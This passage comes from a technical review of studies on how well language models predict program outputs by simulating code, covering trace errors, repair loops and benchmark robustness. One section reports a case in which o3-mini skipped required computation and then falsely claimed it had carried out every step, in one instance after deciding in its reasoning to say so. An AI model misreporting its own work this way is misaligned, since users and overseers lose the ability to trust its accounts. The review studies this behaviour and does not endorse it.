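Revision also broke some correct programs. On DMC, it turned 10.4% of all programs from wrong to correct and 5.0% from correct to wrong, a loss of about one correct program for every two gained. A correct program passes the public tests, so accurate predictions would have given the model no reason to change it. Either the model wrongly predicted that some correct programs would fail, or it rewrote programs that it had predicted would pass.

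Most of this damage did not show up on the public tests, where only 1.2% of programs went from passing to failing. At least 3.8 of the 5.0 points must therefore come from programs that still passed the public tests after the revision but failed a private one.

CWM solved more problems when it wrote ten separate programs and chose among them by predicted output than when it could revise one program up to nine times. Maimon and colleagues think a model tends to patch its first idea instead of trying another. *RLEF* starts from the same observation about earlier models, which did worse when improving code step by step than when making independent attempts. Revision does have the advantage of stopping early, and it used far fewer than ten turns on average.

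### The same loop without the training

Models without the team's training did worse when they used the loop. Qwen3-32B's success rate on a single submission fell by 10.6 points on DMC, from 44.7% to 34.1%, and by 20.1 points on LCB-IO, from 58.6% to 38.5%. The released CWM lost 4.8 and 7.4 points, respectively. The researchers read through some of the runs and found that the model had trouble predicting the outputs and ignored the feedback.

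The losses shrank to 1.4 points on DMC and 0.1 on LCB-IO when Qwen3-32B had ten attempts at each problem. It could still solve nearly all the same problems, but it turned many of its correct programs into incorrect ones.

Two other studies from 2026 also found that simulation is a weak check when a model has no special training for it. In *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code*, Silva and Perera (2026) had GPT-5-mini trace its programs on inputs it made up, then revise the programs. The model made three attempts at each of 37 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. Of the 111 attempts, 54 were correct before simulation, 53 after one round, and 55 after two. The model ran with minimal reasoning, which probably held it back.

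Lee and Huang (2026), in *SolidCoder*, describe a more worrying kind of failure, the false acceptance of an incorrect program. In their example, a program should rotate the list [1, 2, 3] one place to the right, which gives [3, 1, 2], but it returns [2, 3, 1]. A model that simulated the program marked the test as passed, and a real run exposed the error at once. Removing real execution from their own system lowered its score by 7.9 points.

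These results may not hold for the strongest current models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro predict nearly all of CRUXEval's outputs without this training, while Qwen3-32B and GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning are both far from the frontier. But the results show that a repair loop can be harmful if the predictions behind it are poor, so it makes sense to measure a model's accuracy on its own programs before letting it revise them.

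### The missing false acceptance rate

Maimon and colleagues report how often predictions are right overall but do not give separate figures for programs that pass a test and programs that fail it, so the false acceptance rate is unknown.

CWM's overall accuracy of 80.2% is consistent with very different rates of accepting failing programs. Suppose that one case in three is a failure, which is the share of first drafts in the repair experiment that failed a public test. CWM could then accept anywhere from none of the failing programs, if all its errors were on passing cases, to about 59% of them, if all its errors were on failing cases.

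The training may have encouraged the model to predict what a program should print instead of what it does print. For output prediction, the team kept only correct solutions to the contest problems, so predicting the intended output would have earned the full reward every time. The explanations from the first phase work against this habit, since they follow the code even when it is wrong, but reinforcement learning included no wrong solutions on which the habit would have lowered the reward.

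On the other hand, the selection results make a very high false acceptance rate unlikely, at least for CWM. Suppose a problem has 20 candidate programs, of which 13 pass the public tests and 7 fail. If the model accepts all 13 passing programs and 59% of the failing ones, about 4 failing programs tie with the 13, and a random choice among them picks a failing program 24% of the time. A random choice from all 20 would do so 35% of the time, while running the programs would prevent this. If the model made errors like that on most problems, selection using predicted outputs could not have come close to selection using real runs.

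That argument only covers problems with both passing and failing candidates. If all 20 candidates pass or all 20 fail, no prediction error can affect the result, and such problems make the average simulation gap look small. False acceptances do the most harm when only one or two candidates pass, and problems like that are probably a minority in the experiment. A count of predicted passes among the programs that failed would settle the question. The team must have had the data, because it ran the same programs on the same tests to measure the gap.

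### How far public tests can take a filter

Even perfect predictions would not catch wrong programs that pass the public tests. In the repair experiment, when the model received real outputs as feedback, 86.1% of the final programs for DMC passed the public tests but only 65.3% were correct, so about one in four of the passing programs was wrong. On LCB-IO, it was more than one in four.

Silva and Perera call this difference the "overconfidence gap". In their experiments on hard problems, the gap was largest for CodeSIM, a system that accepts a program as soon as it passes the public tests.

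Better feedback also improved scores on the public tests much more than on the private ones. Compared with no feedback, real outputs raised the share of DMC programs that passed the public tests by 11.4 percentage points and the share of correct programs by 4.5. With predicted outputs, the gains were 7.8 and 2.4 points. A model that revises a program until it passes one or two small examples often fixes only what those examples cover.

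Qwen3-32B's results show how this limits selection. When it wrote ten programs for each DMC problem, at least one passed the public tests on 79.0% of the problems, but at least one was correct on only 66.0%. So on at least 13% of the problems, some program passed the public tests but none was correct. On LCB-IO, this happened on almost 17% of the problems.

More tests would help, but some are harder to simulate than others. Public tests tend to be small because they also help explain the task to readers, while private tests often include large inputs. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, models made 2,397 pairs of predictions, each pair for the same Python program on two inputs, one of which made it run longer. In 528 pairs the model was right only on the shorter run, compared with 147 where it was right only on the longer one. A model that is 80%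 or 85% accurate on public tests would therefore probably be less accurate on the private ones.

Heavy arithmetic is another obstacle. Maimon and colleagues call it the main limitation of their method and give multiplying large numbers and computing logarithms as examples. Silva and Perera saw the same problem in CodeSIM, which asks a model to trace a program on a public test that the program has failed. In one such test, the program had to combine eight numbers, most of them nine digits long, using modular arithmetic. The model outlined the steps but never worked out an output, and it relied on the error report in its instructions to conclude that the program was wrong.

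## Errors inside step-by-step simulation

A model can predict a program's output correctly by following the program or by guessing well, and researchers can't tell which from the output alone. To find where a simulation fails, they have to read the intermediate steps. Meta's CWM suits this kind of study because it could write out every step of a run in a fixed format even before its extra training for choosing among programs.

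### How CWM writes a trace

*CWM* (2025) is the technical report in which Meta's FAIR CodeGen team describes the model. The team ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the local variables before each line. It then trained CWM to produce the same record from the code and the input alone. Take this three-line function, called with x = 3:

```python
def f(x):
    y = x + 1
    return y * 2
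```

Each step of the trace gives the variables as they stand, then the line that runs next:

| Step | Variables | Line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 3 | `def f(x):` |
| 2 | x unchanged | `y = x + 1` |
| 3 | x unchanged, y = 4 | `return y * 2` |
| 4 | | `return y * 2`, with the value 8 |

CWM writes two dots for an unchanged value, which keeps the trace short. The value in the last step is the predicted output.

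At each step, the model predicts the values of the variables and which line runs next. No interpreter checks these predictions, and a mistake stays in the record that the model reads when it writes later steps.

The team compared four ways of getting an answer from CWM on CRUXEval:

| How CWM answers | Correct outputs |
|---|---|
| Reasons freely in plain language | 94.3% |
| Writes a full trace | 87.7% |
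| States the output directly | 66.6% |
| Uses the trace format but jumps straight to the return value | 58.1% |

Writing out the steps improves accuracy. Free reasoning scored highest but averaged 1,164 tokens (the short chunks of text a model reads and writes), compared with 497 for a full trace. Its lead came from the last stage of training, which was reinforcement learning on contest problems, mathematics and software tasks. Before that stage, free reasoning scored 83.3%, lower than the 87.3% for full traces.

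Training on traces greatly improves output prediction, but it may not improve other programming skills much. In a test with smaller models, adding traces to the training data raised the CRUXEval score from 44.6% to 73.9%. The share of real software bugs that the models could fix stayed at about 18%.

CWM gets most individual steps right. On CRUXEval, 96.9% of its variable states and 96.5% of its lines matched the real run exactly, and 88.0% of its final outputs were correct. If errors occurred independently at each step, a ten-step trace would have all its variable states right only 73% of the time. Errors probably cluster, so that most traces have none, while in others an early mistake makes many later steps wrong.

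### Where traces and free reasoning go wrong

One of the team's examples is a function that begins with this line:

```python
i = max(sequence.index(value) - len(sequence) // 3, 0)
```

The function then copies the text from position `i` onward. For the text "hosu" and the letter "o", the letter is at position 1 (counting from 0), and a third of the length, rounded down, is also 1. The difference is 0, so `i` is 0 and the function returns "hosu". CWM's trace set `i` to 1 instead. The remaining steps were correct given that value, so the trace ended by returning "osu".

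A trace has only one step for each line, however much the line calculates, so CWM had to compute `i` in a single step. When it reasoned freely, it broke the line into four small calculations and found the correct answer.

Free reasoning fails in other places. The next function changes a list while looping through it:

```python
def f(nums):
    a = 0
    for i in range(len(nums)):
        nums.insert(i, nums[a])
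        a += 1
    return nums
```

For the input [1, 3, -1, 1, -2, 6], every pass inserts another 1, so the result is seven 1s followed by 3, -1, 1, -2 and 6. The trace was correct, but in free reasoning CWM wrote the right list for only three passes. On the fourth it inserted a 3, although the element it had to copy was still a 1. It then double-checked each step, made the same mistake and gave the wrong list as its answer. Rechecking is weak protection against errors if the model can still see its earlier attempt.

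### Long runs

In *Debugging Code World Models*, Rahmani (2026) studied CWM's failures on a larger scale. CWM traced the 800 CRUXEval functions and 723 cases from HumanEval, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per trace. On CRUXEval, 85.0% of the outputs were correct, 14.2% were wrong, and 0.8% of the traces reached the limit before the program ended. On HumanEval, 91.4% were correct, 4.5% were wrong, and 4.1% reached the limit, so nearly half the failures were unfinished traces.

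A short program can have a very long trace. CWM uses about 23 tokens per step on CRUXEval, so 8,000 tokens cover roughly 350 steps. A nested loop over a 30-character string can exceed that. Unfinished traces are easy to recognise because they contain no output, so a system could send those programs to a real interpreter.

One unfinished trace seems to have had a different cause. The program loops over a slice of a list and inserts elements into the list as it goes. A slice in Python is a separate copy, so the loop ends and the program returns [-2, 4, -4]. Rahmani attributes the failure to an endless loop, but that loop probably existed only in CWM's trace.

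With free reasoning, a model can sometimes work out what a loop does as a whole instead of simulating a long run step by step. The CodeGen team tested CWM on whether 230 small programs would ever stop, half of which would not, and it was right 94% of the time with free reasoning. A trace could not settle that question for an endless program. The team warns that real software is much larger and that endless loops are much rarer there.

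Long simulations also go wrong when the model misidentifies the next line of the program. Rahmani gave CWM programs that set five variables and then shuffled their values between 8 and 128 times, using lines such as `a, b, c, d, e = c, e, b, a, d`. Accuracy fell sharply beyond 64 shuffles. CWM typically failed by writing the wrong next line, which made every later state wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, so that CWM only had to predict the values, it was still 90% accurate after 128 shuffles.

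A small script could partly fix this. In code without branches or loops, the next line to execute is the one below, so the script could supply it without running the program. In most programs, however, the next line depends on the values of variables, so a wrong value can still send the trace down the wrong branch.

### Text-valued variables

Strings cause a disproportionate share of the errors. In Rahmani's tests, they made up 46% of the correct outputs on CRUXEval but 73% of the wrong answers. On HumanEval, they made up 17% of the correct outputs and 44% of the wrong answers, though there were only 32 wrong answers in total. Many of the errors involved ordinary operations, such as reversing a string or stripping characters from its end.

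To test this directly, Rahmani chained simple functions together, each taking the result of the one before. CWM correctly predicted the output of all 70 five-function chains that worked on numbers, lists, single characters and other non-text data. For text, Rahmani kept only the 15 functions whose output CWM could predict at least 90% of the time when each was used alone. CWM's accuracy on chains of these functions fell from 75% for chains of two to 58% for three, 39% for four and 25% for five.

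Accuracy on single text functions averaged 95.3%. If errors were independent, a chain of five would be correct about 79% of the time, so something about chaining text operations makes each one harder.

Rahmani blames tokenization, the step that cuts text into tokens before the model sees it. The cuts depend on the neighbouring characters, so the separator "-." is one token on its own, but inside "a-.-.b" the same characters are grouped into different tokens. When CWM had to split "a-.-.b" at each "-.", it answered "a", "-" and "b" instead of "a", an empty string and "b".

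The explanation is plausible, but some of the difference may come from the amount of data. Some of the text functions repeat a text or put a separator between all its letters, so the text can grow quickly along a chain, whereas the list functions add or remove at most one element. The experiment does not separate these two causes, but a comparison with a model that reads single characters would help do so.

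Rahmani also rewrote the failed programs so that more of the work appeared in the trace, splitting complicated lines into several simple ones and turning some text operations into loops over single characters. Accuracy rose from 85.0% to 90.4% on CRUXEval, but only from 25% to 28% on chains of five text functions. The scores could not fall, because Rahmani rewrote only the programs that CWM had got wrong. Someone using predictions instead of running the code would not know which programs to rewrite, and the added loops make traces longer.

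### Kinds of error in reasoning models

Unlike CWM, which uses a strict format, most models simulate code in plain language. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) examines the errors that four of these models make. The models were DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet, and the programs were 427 reference solutions from HumanEval and from the medium and hard problems of LiveCodeBench. For each program, every model predicted the output for five regular inputs, five edge cases such as very long or empty inputs, and two invalid inputs that cause an error.

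The models were between 85% and 98% accurate, depending on the model and the kind of input. Together they failed on 5.9% of the regular inputs and 10.8% of the edge cases. Several researchers then read the failed reasoning and sorted the errors into nine types. The table gives each type's share of the 1,400 failures they counted on regular and edge inputs.

| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
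| Computation | 48% | Gemini works out 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 instead of 8 |
| Indexing | 9% | Claude runs a loop that should count down from -11 to 0, and so never starts, as if it counted up |
| Misreported final output | 8% | Gemini reaches "aaayyyaba" and reports "aaayyyaab" |
| Skipped statements | 8% | Gemini leaves out lines that update a value inside a loop |
| Unchecked facts or logic | 7% | Claude treats 2,639 as prime, although it is 7 × 13 × 29 |
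| Misread input | 7% | A model misjudges the length of the input |
| Control flow | 6% | Gemini judges two different characters of a text to be equal |
| Built-in functions | 4% | Claude gives a wrong value for an MD5 hash, a scrambled code computed from a text |
| Invented results | 2% | Gemini reports a time-limit error that never happened |

Abdollahi and colleagues call control flow the second most common error type, but it ranks seventh in their counts. Computation errors include mistakes in arithmetic, rounding, converting between number formats and counting. For example, Gemini counted a list of 50 "a"s and 50 "b"s as 48 + 48 = 96 elements.

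More than half the failures began in plain statements such as assignments. On average, the programs that the models got wrong had fewer branches than the others and were not significantly longer. A system that decides which programs to run should therefore consider the input and the calculations as well as the complexity of the code.

All the programs were correct solutions, so the study could not reveal cases where a model accepts a buggy program. Skipped statements are a likely cause of such cases, because a model that skips the line with the bug may well predict the expected output.

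Abdollahi and colleagues also tested whether a calculator could correct the computation errors. For each error, they wrote the right calculation by hand in Python, ran it, and gave the model the result and the correct part of its earlier reasoning. The number of errors fell from 439 to 181. In the remaining cases, some models did not use the supplied result or made a new mistake later. A model that had to decide when to use a calculator would probably correct fewer errors, because in this test people had already located each mistake and written the calculation.

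### Right answers with wrong traces

A model can also give the right output after a faulty simulation, or with no simulation at all. La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2024) saw this in *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models* when they asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to simulate sorting programs. On long lists, the model stopped following the algorithm and wrote the numbers in order. The answers were accurate because the programs sorted correctly, but the model would have given the same answer for a faulty sorting program.

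*Assessing Coherency and Consistency of Code Execution Reasoning by Large Language Models* (ICSE 2026) examined how coherently 16 models simulate programs. It calls a simulation coherent if its steps could fit together in a real run of the program, even if some values are wrong. On HumanEval, 81.42% of the simulations were coherent, but only 46.92% of those ended in the right output. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 had the most incoherent simulations, mostly because they took shortcuts based on natural language. Stronger models may be better at guessing what a program should do, and so have less need to trace its steps.

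The study also compared each model's performance across different tests of the same program, accounting for whether the tests followed the same path through the code. Consistency was random in 48.87% of cases, weak in 45.37%, and strong in less than 6%. A correct prediction on one public test was therefore poor evidence that the model would get the next test right. Most of the 16 models had no special training in reasoning, so newer models may well be more consistent.

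A model may give an answer that doesn't follow from its trace, even when the trace is correct. In *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026), 12 open models wrote traces for CRUXEval functions and then stated the output. The output agreed with the model's own trace in only 23% to 74% of cases, depending on the model.

Somov and colleagues then edited the traces, correcting wrong ones and planting errors in correct ones, and asked for the output again. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, had agreed with its own trace 74% of the time, but it followed the edited trace only 17% of the time. The researchers suggest that stronger models can work out the answer directly from the code. Ignoring a planted error is reasonable when the model can still read the program. But the models were generally even less likely to follow a correction than a planted error, so correcting a trace is an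 unreliable way to correct a prediction. The team had switched off the Qwen models' extended reasoning, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length.

Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list:

```python
def largest(xs):
    best = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

Suppose a program's name suggests that it returns the largest number in a list, but the program starts from 0 and updates that value only when it finds a greater number. For [3, 7, 2], it returns 7, which a model can predict either by following the loop or by reading the name and picking the largest number. For [-4, -1], it returns 0 because neither number is greater than 0. A model that follows the loop predicts this correctly, but one that relies on the name predicts -1. Because -1 is what the program should return, that model accepts the faulty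 program.

Only the trace could have distinguished the two models on the first list. If the trace skips the loop or contains values that the program never produces, the correct answer of 7 is no reason to trust the prediction for [-4, -1]. A verdict can be right even when the trace is wrong, but a wrong trace should lower confidence in the model's next prediction, especially on programs that may contain bugs. A sound trace should not raise confidence by as much, because the model may have reached its answer in another way.

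### Predictions presented as real runs

Asking the model whether it followed the program is not a reliable check either. In an undated post, the researchers Halstead and Westover describe giving OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini a short program that finds a number's prime factors. They told it to carry out every step of the algorithm exactly, then report whether it had skipped any. The input was 6,340,427 (1,861 × 3,407), so the program would have had to try 1,860 divisors before finding the smaller factor.

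The model made a few quick checks, wrongly concluded that the number was prime, and often told the user that it had skipped nothing. In one case, its reasoning summary showed that it had recognised it was breaking the instructions and decided to claim it had followed them.

The program contained a misleading comment, "test with a prime number". When the researchers removed the comment, o3-mini still called the number prime in almost every case, but it claimed much less often to have done a full search. They think the comment made the model more confident that a full search would give the same answer.

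Halstead and Westover trace the model's false claims about its reasoning to training in which a second model graded the answers without seeing the reasoning. The grader could not check such claims, so a false one could score as well as a true one. They found more false claims from o1 than from o1-preview, which they say had not gone through this stage, but the two models may differ in other ways. They also consider whether a request to try thousands of divisors by hand is so unreasonable that the model treated it as a request to pretend.

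These are early reasoning models, and the post does not show how often current ones make such claims. False claims still matter in any system that mixes predicted and real outputs, because the two look the same. The software that runs the programs should label which outputs are real, since the model's account of what it ran may be false.

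## Altered inputs, renamed variables and crashing programs

A model that can follow a program for one input should also be able to follow it for a similar input or with renamed variables, while one that has only learned a benchmark's answers will do worse when the questions change. Spiess and colleagues used this idea to check how much of a high CRUXEval score reflects an ability to predict new outputs. They tested 14 models, the newest being Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025).

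### Ten new inputs for each program

The researchers changed the content of each function's original input but not its type, so a list of numbers stayed a list of numbers. They ran the function on each new input and recorded the output, and put the inputs that caused a crash in a separate set. For 684 of the 800 functions, they obtained ten different new inputs that didn't crash the function. The models received CRUXEval's usual prompt, which asks for only the output.

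| Model | Original input | New inputs | Functions with all new inputs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% |
| Nemotron 14B | 67.3% | 65.1% | 33.5% |

GPT-5.2 lost almost 20 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost none. GPT-5 Nano, a small, cheap model that OpenAI released four months before GPT-5.2, also held steady. Scores changed little for the 11 open models, the best of which was NVIDIA's Nemotron 14B.

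GPT-5.2's errors were concentrated in certain functions. It predicted all ten outputs correctly for 56% of the functions, compared with the roughly 10% expected if its errors had been spread evenly. On the remaining functions, it predicted the wrong output for nearly half of the new inputs.

This matters when choosing between programs for a task with more than one public test. The published figures imply that, given two of the ten inputs at random, GPT-5.2 would predict both outputs correctly for 68% to 77% of the functions. Its 99% score on the original inputs would suggest about 98%.

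### Renamed variables and rewritten code

Spiess and colleagues also kept the original inputs and changed the code. In one version, they replaced the names in each function with names drawn at random from 50 large Python projects, so the new names were ordinary for a programmer but unrelated to what the function did. In another, they rewrote the code without changing its behaviour, for example by swapping the two sides of a comparison, turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or inserting lines that have no effect.

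GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 75.8% when names in the code were changed, and to 76.4% when the code was rewritten. In the same two conditions, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 99.2% to 98.4% and 95.8%, and GPT-5 Nano from 97.2% to 93.9% and 87.9%. Most of the open models lost no more than a few points.

A second study of the same two leading models found the opposite effect of renaming. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, replaced names with random strings such as `eAJMfVcq`. A later version of the paper includes GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. After renaming, GPT-5.2's score rose from 86.0% to 87.0% on CRUXEval and from 97.1% to 98.5% on LiveCodeBench. Gemini 3's score fell from 76.8% to 66.2% on CRUXEval and from 100% to 68.1% on LiveCodeBench.

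The two studies used different methods, which could easily have affected the results. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska asked the models to explain their answers, told them when an answer was wrong, and let them try up to five times within five minutes. They made up to two altered versions of each program and seem to have counted the program as solved if the model got either version right, which would favour the altered code. None of this explains why Gemini 3 did so much worse in their study than in the other one. Renaming probably has no fixed effect on either model, and how researchers ask the questions can affect the results more than the names do.

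Orvalho and Kwiatkowska report much larger losses from changes to loops. When they moved the last one or two passes of a loop into separate lines after it, GPT-5.2's score on LiveCodeBench fell from 97.1% to 29.0% and Gemini 3's from 100% to 29.6%. These drops may be largely an artefact of how the scores were calculated, because the percentages appear to be shares of all programs in the benchmark, including those with no suitable loop to change. If only about 30% of the programs had such a loop, both models would have been almost perfect on those programs. That would also explain why two different models fell so far and ended up within a point of each other.

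### More decisions along the path

Spiess and colleagues also counted the decisions in each program's run. Each pass through a loop counts as one decision, and so does each condition checked. A loop containing an `if` with two conditions adds three decisions per pass, or six if it runs twice.

Averaged over all 14 models, accuracy was 59% for runs with at most one decision and 34% for runs with 28 or more. The decline was uneven, with accuracy at 45% for five decisions and 48% for 11 to 15. The relation between accuracy and the number of decisions was weak, and the average mostly reflects small open models.

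The one exception was Gemini 3 Pro, whose correctly predicted runs tended to have more decisions than the ones it got wrong. But it made only about 50 errors on the 684 functions, so a handful of odd programs could explain this. CRUXEval's functions are also very short. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* found that even the strongest model it tested lost 16 points on longer runs of full programs, so Gemini's result is not good evidence that long runs are easy.

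### Programs that crash

The altered inputs also caused 834 crashes, which CRUXEval had left out. When a Python program crashes, it raises an *exception*, an error with a type and a message. For example, asking for the fifth element of a three-element list raises an IndexError. Spiess and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if the model named the right type, gave the right message or used a telling phrase such as "infinite" for an endless loop.

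With the usual prompt, GPT-5.2 named the exception in only 15% of the crashing runs. The prompt didn't mention crashes, and the model was told to fill in the output as a plain value and add no extra information.

The researchers then added one sentence telling the model to give the exception's type and message if the code raised one, and replaced one of the two sample questions with a function that crashes. With these changes, GPT-5.2 named the exception in 81% of cases. In another version of the prompt, they asked the models to track the type of every variable, such as number or text. In a final version, they combined the two requests.

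| Model | Crashes named: usual prompt | Exceptions mentioned | Combined prompt | Normal runs right: usual prompt | Combined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.8% | 80.6% | 81.3% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 72.0% | 88.5% | 89.9% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.6% | 98.2% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

The figures for normal runs combine the original and new inputs. On the original inputs alone, the combined prompt lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 99.1% to 76.2%. In about 4% of the cases it had previously got right, the model predicted an exception that did not happen. The researchers could not explain the rest of the decline.

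The models therefore failed to predict crashes mostly because of how the question was worded. Even Gemini 3 Pro, which made almost no mistakes on normal runs, missed half the crashes until the prompt allowed for them. Spiess and colleagues suggest that the models followed their instructions too literally and made up a plausible output because the prompt asked for one.

The figures for different exceptions fit this explanation. With the usual prompt, GPT-5.2 correctly predicted 83% of the KeyErrors, which occur when a program looks up an entry that a dictionary doesn't have. It correctly predicted only 5% of the TypeErrors, the most common exception, which occur when a program does something like adding a number to text. A missing dictionary entry leaves nothing obvious to return, whereas a model can easily produce a plausible result for a mismatched addition.

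If a model makes up an output for a program that would crash, it can wrongly accept that program, as it did with candidate C in the earlier example of counting even numbers. This error is more likely when the prompt doesn't let the model answer that the program crashes. A model can also wrongly reject a program because it predicts a crash that wouldn't happen.

For GPT-5.2, the combined prompt gives more correct predictions overall when more than about 7.5% of runs crash, because it gained 66.5 points on crashing runs and lost 5.4 on normal ones. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro did at least as well with the combined prompt on both kinds of run, so for them there is no reason to use a prompt that leaves out crashes.

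Some crashes are hard to predict from the code alone because they depend on facts outside it, such as the contents of a data file. *CRANE-LLM* (2026) gave three models information recorded while machine learning notebooks were running. All three became better at predicting whether the code would crash, and the benefit was greater when they also had to explain the cause.

### Why GPT-5.2 did so badly

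Spiess and colleagues conclude that even leading models lack robustness when they predict outputs. That seems too broad, because GPT-5.2 was probably answering without any reasoning. The researchers used each model's default settings because, they said, many developers do the same. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-5.2*, lists the default reasoning effort as "none". For that setting, it recommends asking the model to think or outline its steps, but CRUXEval's prompt told the model to give only the answer.

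The two models that held steady both reason by default. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* lists medium as the default reasoning level for GPT-5 Nano, and Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* lists "high" for Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison was therefore between one model that had to answer at once and two that could work through the program first. Spiess and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 Nano may be more robust because OpenAI stored its weights at lower precision. The difference in reasoning settings is a simpler explanation for why it beat a larger and newer model.

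Orvalho and Kwiatkowska report an exchange that shows the danger of answering before working through the problem. A program finds the largest product of any group of numbers from the list [-4, -5, -4]. GPT-5.2 answered 80, then wrote an explanation in which the product of all three numbers was -80. When told it was wrong, it gave the right answer, 20.

GPT-5.2 got 99% on the original benchmark, but fell to between 76% and 80% after every change that Spiess and colleagues made, whether to the input, the names, the code or the prompt. Without reasoning, a score in that lower range would be respectable, as CWM gets 66.6% when it states the output directly. The 99% is more surprising, and a lack of reasoning does not explain it.

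Memorised answers could explain this. CRUXEval has been public since 2024, and OpenAI's developer page for *GPT-5.2* lists a knowledge cutoff of 31 August 2025. A model that had memorised the benchmark's answers would do well on the original questions but have to rely on its real ability for new ones.

But memorization doesn't easily explain the result with the combined prompt, which left the functions and inputs unchanged yet still lowered accuracy by 23 points. A model that had memorized the answers should have recalled most of them despite a few added sentences and a new example. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's score of 86.0% on the original functions raises the same problem. Either the model's recall depended closely on the wording of the usual prompt, or the original run differed in some other way. If only that run had accidentally used reasoning, the results would look much the same.

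Repeating the experiment at several reasoning levels would help settle the question. It would also help to count how often GPT-5.2's wrong answers on new inputs matched the output for the original input, which is the error one would expect if it were recalling a memorized answer. Until then, the 99% is a poor measure of GPT-5.2's ability without reasoning, and the scores of 76% to 80% probably don't reflect its ability when it does reason.

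### Predicting which programs break the rules

*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, published in September 2026, describes a test that changes the meaning of the programming language itself, rather than just a program's names and inputs. Models received a program in a small C-like language, along with the language's grammar and formal rules. They had to predict whether the program would run successfully and, if not, which rule it broke.

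The test began with 491 valid programs from three sources. People had written 162 of them, with a median length of 19 lines. A language model had translated another 165 from C++, with a median of 106 lines. A tool that assembles random valid code had generated the other 164, with a median of 786 lines. The researchers made five broken copies of each program, each with one mistake:

- a `break` command outside any loop
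- a `continue` command outside any loop
- a division by zero
- a remainder after division by zero
- a variable that the program never declared.

Only one program in six was therefore valid, and a model that approved everything would have scored 17%.

The researchers then altered the language in two ways. In one version, they swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that `+` meant subtraction and `*` meant division. In the other, they replaced operators and keywords with unfamiliar symbols. They changed the programs to match, so each one still did the same thing. A model that followed the supplied rules should therefore have given the same answers.

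The models were open and had 3 to 32 billion parameters. With the rules in one standard notation, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, one of the strongest, scored as follows.

| Programs | Normal symbols | Swapped symbols | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 99% | 77% | 98% |
| Translated by a model | 98% | 75% | 92% |
| Randomly generated | 89% | 58% | 68% |

On the short programs, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B handled new symbols almost perfectly but had trouble overriding the usual meanings of familiar symbols when those meanings were swapped. Most of the other models did worse with the new symbols than with the swapped ones, as did DeepSeek-Qwen 14B when the rules were written in a more detailed notation.

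In the swapped language, where `*` means division, `3045 * 0` divides by zero and stops the program. A model that still reads `*` as multiplication predicts a result of 0 and approves the broken program. The researchers found that models did worse on these errors after the swap. Missing all of them would lower a model's score by about 17 points.

### How often models wrongly approve a program

The most common error on the shorter programs was *false success*, in which a model predicts that an invalid program will run. On the programs written by people, the three strongest models each made between 661 and 1,028 mistakes across all versions of the language, of which between 509 and 779 were false successes. On the translated programs, 695 of DeepSeek-Qwen 32B's 822 mistakes were false successes.

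This is partly because five of every six programs in the test were invalid, which left many more chances for a false success than for a false alarm. On the randomly generated programs, the three models each approved between 372 and 1,484 of the 4,920 invalid programs and rejected between 341 and 453 of the 984 valid ones. Those are error rates of 8% to 30% on invalid programs and 35% to 46% on valid ones, so the models were unreliable in both directions on long, strange programs, not simply too lenient.

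A study in which half of the programs were faulty gives better evidence that models miss faults more often than they invent them. Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, gave 14 models 500 tasks from a competition for tools that check software. Each task consisted of a C program of up to 400 lines and a property it was meant to have, such as never writing outside its memory.

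All 14 models were better at confirming that a property held than at detecting a violation. Every model was right on more than 84% of the programs that had the property, but four of them caught fewer than half of the violations. Claude Opus 4.7, the best, missed 8.0% of the violations and wrongly reported one in 1.7% of the programs without any. The models answered without step-by-step reasoning, so these figures may understate what they can do.

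As programs got longer, most models still confirmed sound programs about as well, but they missed more violations. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 77.7% of violations in programs of 101 to 200 lines. Qwen3-32B caught 90.0% in programs of up to 25 lines and 32.1% in programs of 101 to 200 lines.

Bayer and colleagues had a language model sort the 1,069 missed violations by cause. In 44% of them, the tested model's response overlooked the unusual case that triggers the fault. In 27%, the response identified the fault but gave reasons for treating it as harmless, much as GPT-4's response did with the miscounted consonants in "Mary" in the counterfeit study.

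The researchers also trained the small model Qwen3-8B on about 3,200 records of real bugs from *symbolic execution*, which analyses a program for many possible inputs at once by treating each input as an unknown, as in algebra. With reasoning also switched on, the trained model caught 67.3% of violations, up from 49.4% before. Training on the same programs without the records made the model worse, so the gain did not come from seeing more C code.

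### Programs that never stop

A program stuck in an endless loop fails without producing an output or an error. Spiess and colleagues tested models on 36 such cases from 11 functions. With the usual prompt, GPT-5.2 recognised none of them, GPT-5 Nano 28% and Gemini 3 Pro 64%.

Bayer and colleagues give an example in which the cause is easy to miss. The variable `x` is an unsigned integer, meaning that it can't be negative, and it may start with any value:

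```c
while (x != 0) {
    x = x - 2;
}
```

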